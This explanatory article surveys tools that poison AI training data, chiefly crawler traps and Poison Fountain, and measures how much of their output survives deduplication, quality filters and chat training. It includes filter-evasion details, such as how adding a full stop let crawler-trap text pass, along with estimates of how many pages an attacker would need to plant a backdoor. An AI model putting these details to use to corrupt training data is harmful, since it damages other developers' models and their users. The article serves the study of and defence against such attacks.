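Opponents of AI have built tools to feed crawlers nonsense. A *crawler trap*, or tarpit, leads a crawler into an endless maze of generated pages. Two such tools, Nepenthes and Iocaine, came out in January 2025. Nepenthes generates its pages with a Markov chain, a simple program that picks each word according to which words followed the previous ones in some source text. Short stretches sound plausible, but the page as a whole makes no sense. Nepenthes sends its pages slowly to keep the crawler waiting. Iocaine's pages contain little more than strings of words and links to other parts of the maze. Both tools are mainly meant to waste the crawler's time and bandwidth.

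Poison Fountain, which drew press coverage in January 2026, is meant to damage the models themselves. On its website, the project calls machine intelligence a threat to the human species and says "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". According to Futurism, a project insider told The Register that the members work for major US AI companies. The insider also said that nobody can stop the technology now that it has spread around the world, which leaves only "weapons". Website owners set their servers to forward crawlers' requests to the project, which answers each one with newly generated text or code containing deliberate errors.

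In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues at CISPA downloaded 2,000 responses from the poisoning tool Poison Fountain and had three people check 322 of them. The checkers found an error in 68%, most often broken logic, a misused software function or an invented fact. They found no error in the rest, so a developer who trained on those responses would be getting usable data.

Some of the output has reached the archives that developers use. The researchers found 564 documents from three of these sites in Common Crawl, and one Nepenthes page in FineWeb, a public training set. That is more than the 250 documents used to plant a backdoor in the laboratory, but Poison Fountain's errors share no trigger and vary from page to page. The 564 documents would make up about 0.00003% of a single crawl of 2 billion pages.

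Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how Poison Fountain or a crawler trap affects a trained model. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found that 39.5% of the threads on Poison Fountain's Reddit forum contained a claim that it works, and 16.3% contained scepticism. The developer wrote more than half of the posts.

### Harm to other models

Critics worry that such poison will hurt the wrong people. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that the specialised systems in hospitals, banks and government agencies are more attractive targets than the big chatbots, because they often learn from narrower data and go through fewer checks. DFRLab worries similarly about small developers and open models, which depend more on public archives. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* extends the concern to developers working in languages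 with little text online, where an attacker could more easily flood the available material.

These warnings are most convincing when the poison targets a particular subject, such as one drug. Poison Fountain's errors don't target any subject, and a hospital that trains models on its own records will never collect them. They are more likely to reach a small group that trains on raw web pages, much as Nightshade is a bigger risk for small image projects than for large companies.

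Some tools are designed to spare crawlers that follow the rules. *Discourse Poison Fountain*, a plugin for forum software, adds links to the poison and hides them from visitors. By default, it also lists the poisoned pages as off limits in robots.txt, the file that contains a site's instructions for crawlers, so only crawlers that ignore those instructions collect the poison. Poison Fountain's own server gives no such warning, because it returns generated content even when a crawler requests robots.txt.

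### Keeping poison out of the training data

The next table compares how six defences deal with the aims of text poisoning. It mostly omits unlearnable text, because a developer who discards such text gives its owner what she wanted. But a developer can undo her protection by cleaning up odd characters or hidden passages.

| Defence | Most useful against | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Source selection | False beliefs and general damage from known sites | Poison of any kind on ordinary sites |
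| Deduplication | False beliefs that spread by copying | Poison that varies its wording |
| Quality filters | General damage and backdoors that rely on gibberish | False beliefs in fluent prose, faulty code that looks normal |
| Checks against trusted references | False beliefs on well-documented subjects | Backdoors, false beliefs on little-known subjects |
| Tests of the finished model | General damage, false beliefs that the tester asks about | Backdoors with an unknown trigger |
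| Later clean training | False beliefs, backdoors whose effect the developer knows | Most other backdoors |

Source selection means choosing which websites to train on. DFRLab recommends auditing Common Crawl and filtering out harmful material before training, which would remove Pravda's own pages. But the same claims can appear on sites that nobody would block. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reports that Wikipedia contributors had repeatedly used Pravda sites as sources. Blocking Poison Fountain's own address also isn't enough, because its output appears on the websites that forward crawlers to it.

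Comment sections are another way onto ordinary sites. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates how often a poisoned comment would end up in a training set. The researchers found comments on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl. They replaced real comments with poison in their own copies of the pages and put these through the steps that developers use to prepare web text. Extracting the text from the page preserved 71.9% of the poisoned comments, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters. For a random page, the chance of success is therefore

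0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or 0.13%. To get 250 poisoned pages into the training data, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with a program that posts comments automatically. Whether 250 would be enough is less clear. The documents in the backdoor experiment were much longer than these comments, which averaged fewer than 40 words. The estimate also comes from a simulation of one open pipeline, and some websites would block the program. A developer could close this route by removing all comments before training, but would lose a lot of harmless discussion too.

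Deduplication removes documents that repeat each other. It should help against a network that republishes the same articles on many sites, and it could cut the 17 archived copies of the RT article to one. Deduplication had no effect on how many poisoned comments got through, probably because each was only a small part of a different page. Poison Fountain avoids deduplication by generating new text each time, and 98% of the 2,000 responses that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues collected were unique.

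Quality filters mainly check the form of a text. In one test by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, only 16.4% of the crawler-trap output survived filtering, but 91.9% survived when they added a full stop to the end of each paragraph. A public filter for code let through 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. AI developers usually take code from such sites rather than from web pages, but a tool called Slopinator already packages Poison Fountain's code as GitHub projects.

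The filters in the comment experiment were no better at detecting poison. They passed 5.5% of the pages with poisoned comments and 7.2% of the pages with real comments, so most rejections had nothing to do with the attack.

Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training, which works a little like purifying an image. In the comment study, this removed gibberish, as well as poison meant to make a model repeat its instructions. But about two thirds of the false claims survived, because a good rewrite keeps the original meaning.

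To catch false claims, a developer has to compare them with something reliable. In their medical study, Alber and colleagues used a database of known relationships between medical terms and reported catching about nine in ten harmful passages. But they checked a model's output, not its training data, and few subjects have such a database.

General language models are poor checkers of poisoned text. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues asked six of them to find the errors in Poison Fountain's output and compared the results with human judgments. On a scale where 0 means agreement by chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the models scored between 0.16 and 0.57, while the human checkers scored 0.92 when compared with one another. Even a perfect checker could not verify claims in a data void, where it has no trustworthy source to consult.

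### Testing and retraining a finished model

Standard tests should reveal general damage, but in the laboratory they missed the narrower attacks. A developer who suspects that a model has learned a particular falsehood can ask the model about it. DFRLab's method is to give a base model the start of a known propaganda article and see whether it completes the text. This can show that the model memorised the article, but a failure to complete it doesn't prove that the model never trained on it. A backdoor is much harder to find, because the tester would have to guess the trigger.

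The experiments with poisoned comments suggest that false beliefs can be fixed without full retraining, although DFRLab says nothing else can fix a model once harmful content is in its weights. The researchers trained five small models from scratch on text that favoured one company or product over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, then gave them clean chat training. They measured how often each model preferred the planted answer to the same answer with the names swapped. The table shows the increase over a clean model of the same size, in percentage points.

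| Weights in the model | 0.001% poison, before chat training | After | 0.1% poison, before chat training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 1.8 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 3.1 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 4.2 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 1.5 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Chat training removed most of the bias in the two largest models, regardless of the dose. These results are for poison written as a conversation between a user and an assistant. When the researchers left out the speaker labels, which also makes the poison harder to filter, the largest model showed no remaining effect.

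In the 2024 study by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, by contrast, planted beliefs persisted through chat training in models of up to 7 billion weights. The two teams used different chat data, and the newer study tested only three pairs of names, so it is too early to say that chat training reliably removes false beliefs.

The results before chat training also help show whether a false belief depends on the amount of poison or on its share of the data. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per weight. With 0.001% of its data poisoned, the largest model therefore trained on about 520,000 poisoned tokens, and its bias rose by 11.2 points. With 0.01% poisoned, the 150-million-weight model trained on about 600,000, and its bias rose by 16 points. The larger model had almost nine times as much clean text, yet the effect was only about a third smaller. Clean text seems to weaken a planted preference,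 but by much less than its volume would suggest. The comparison is rough because the models also differed in size.

Clean training is less dependable against backdoors, unless the developer knows what behaviour to train against, as Souly and colleagues did in their experiments.
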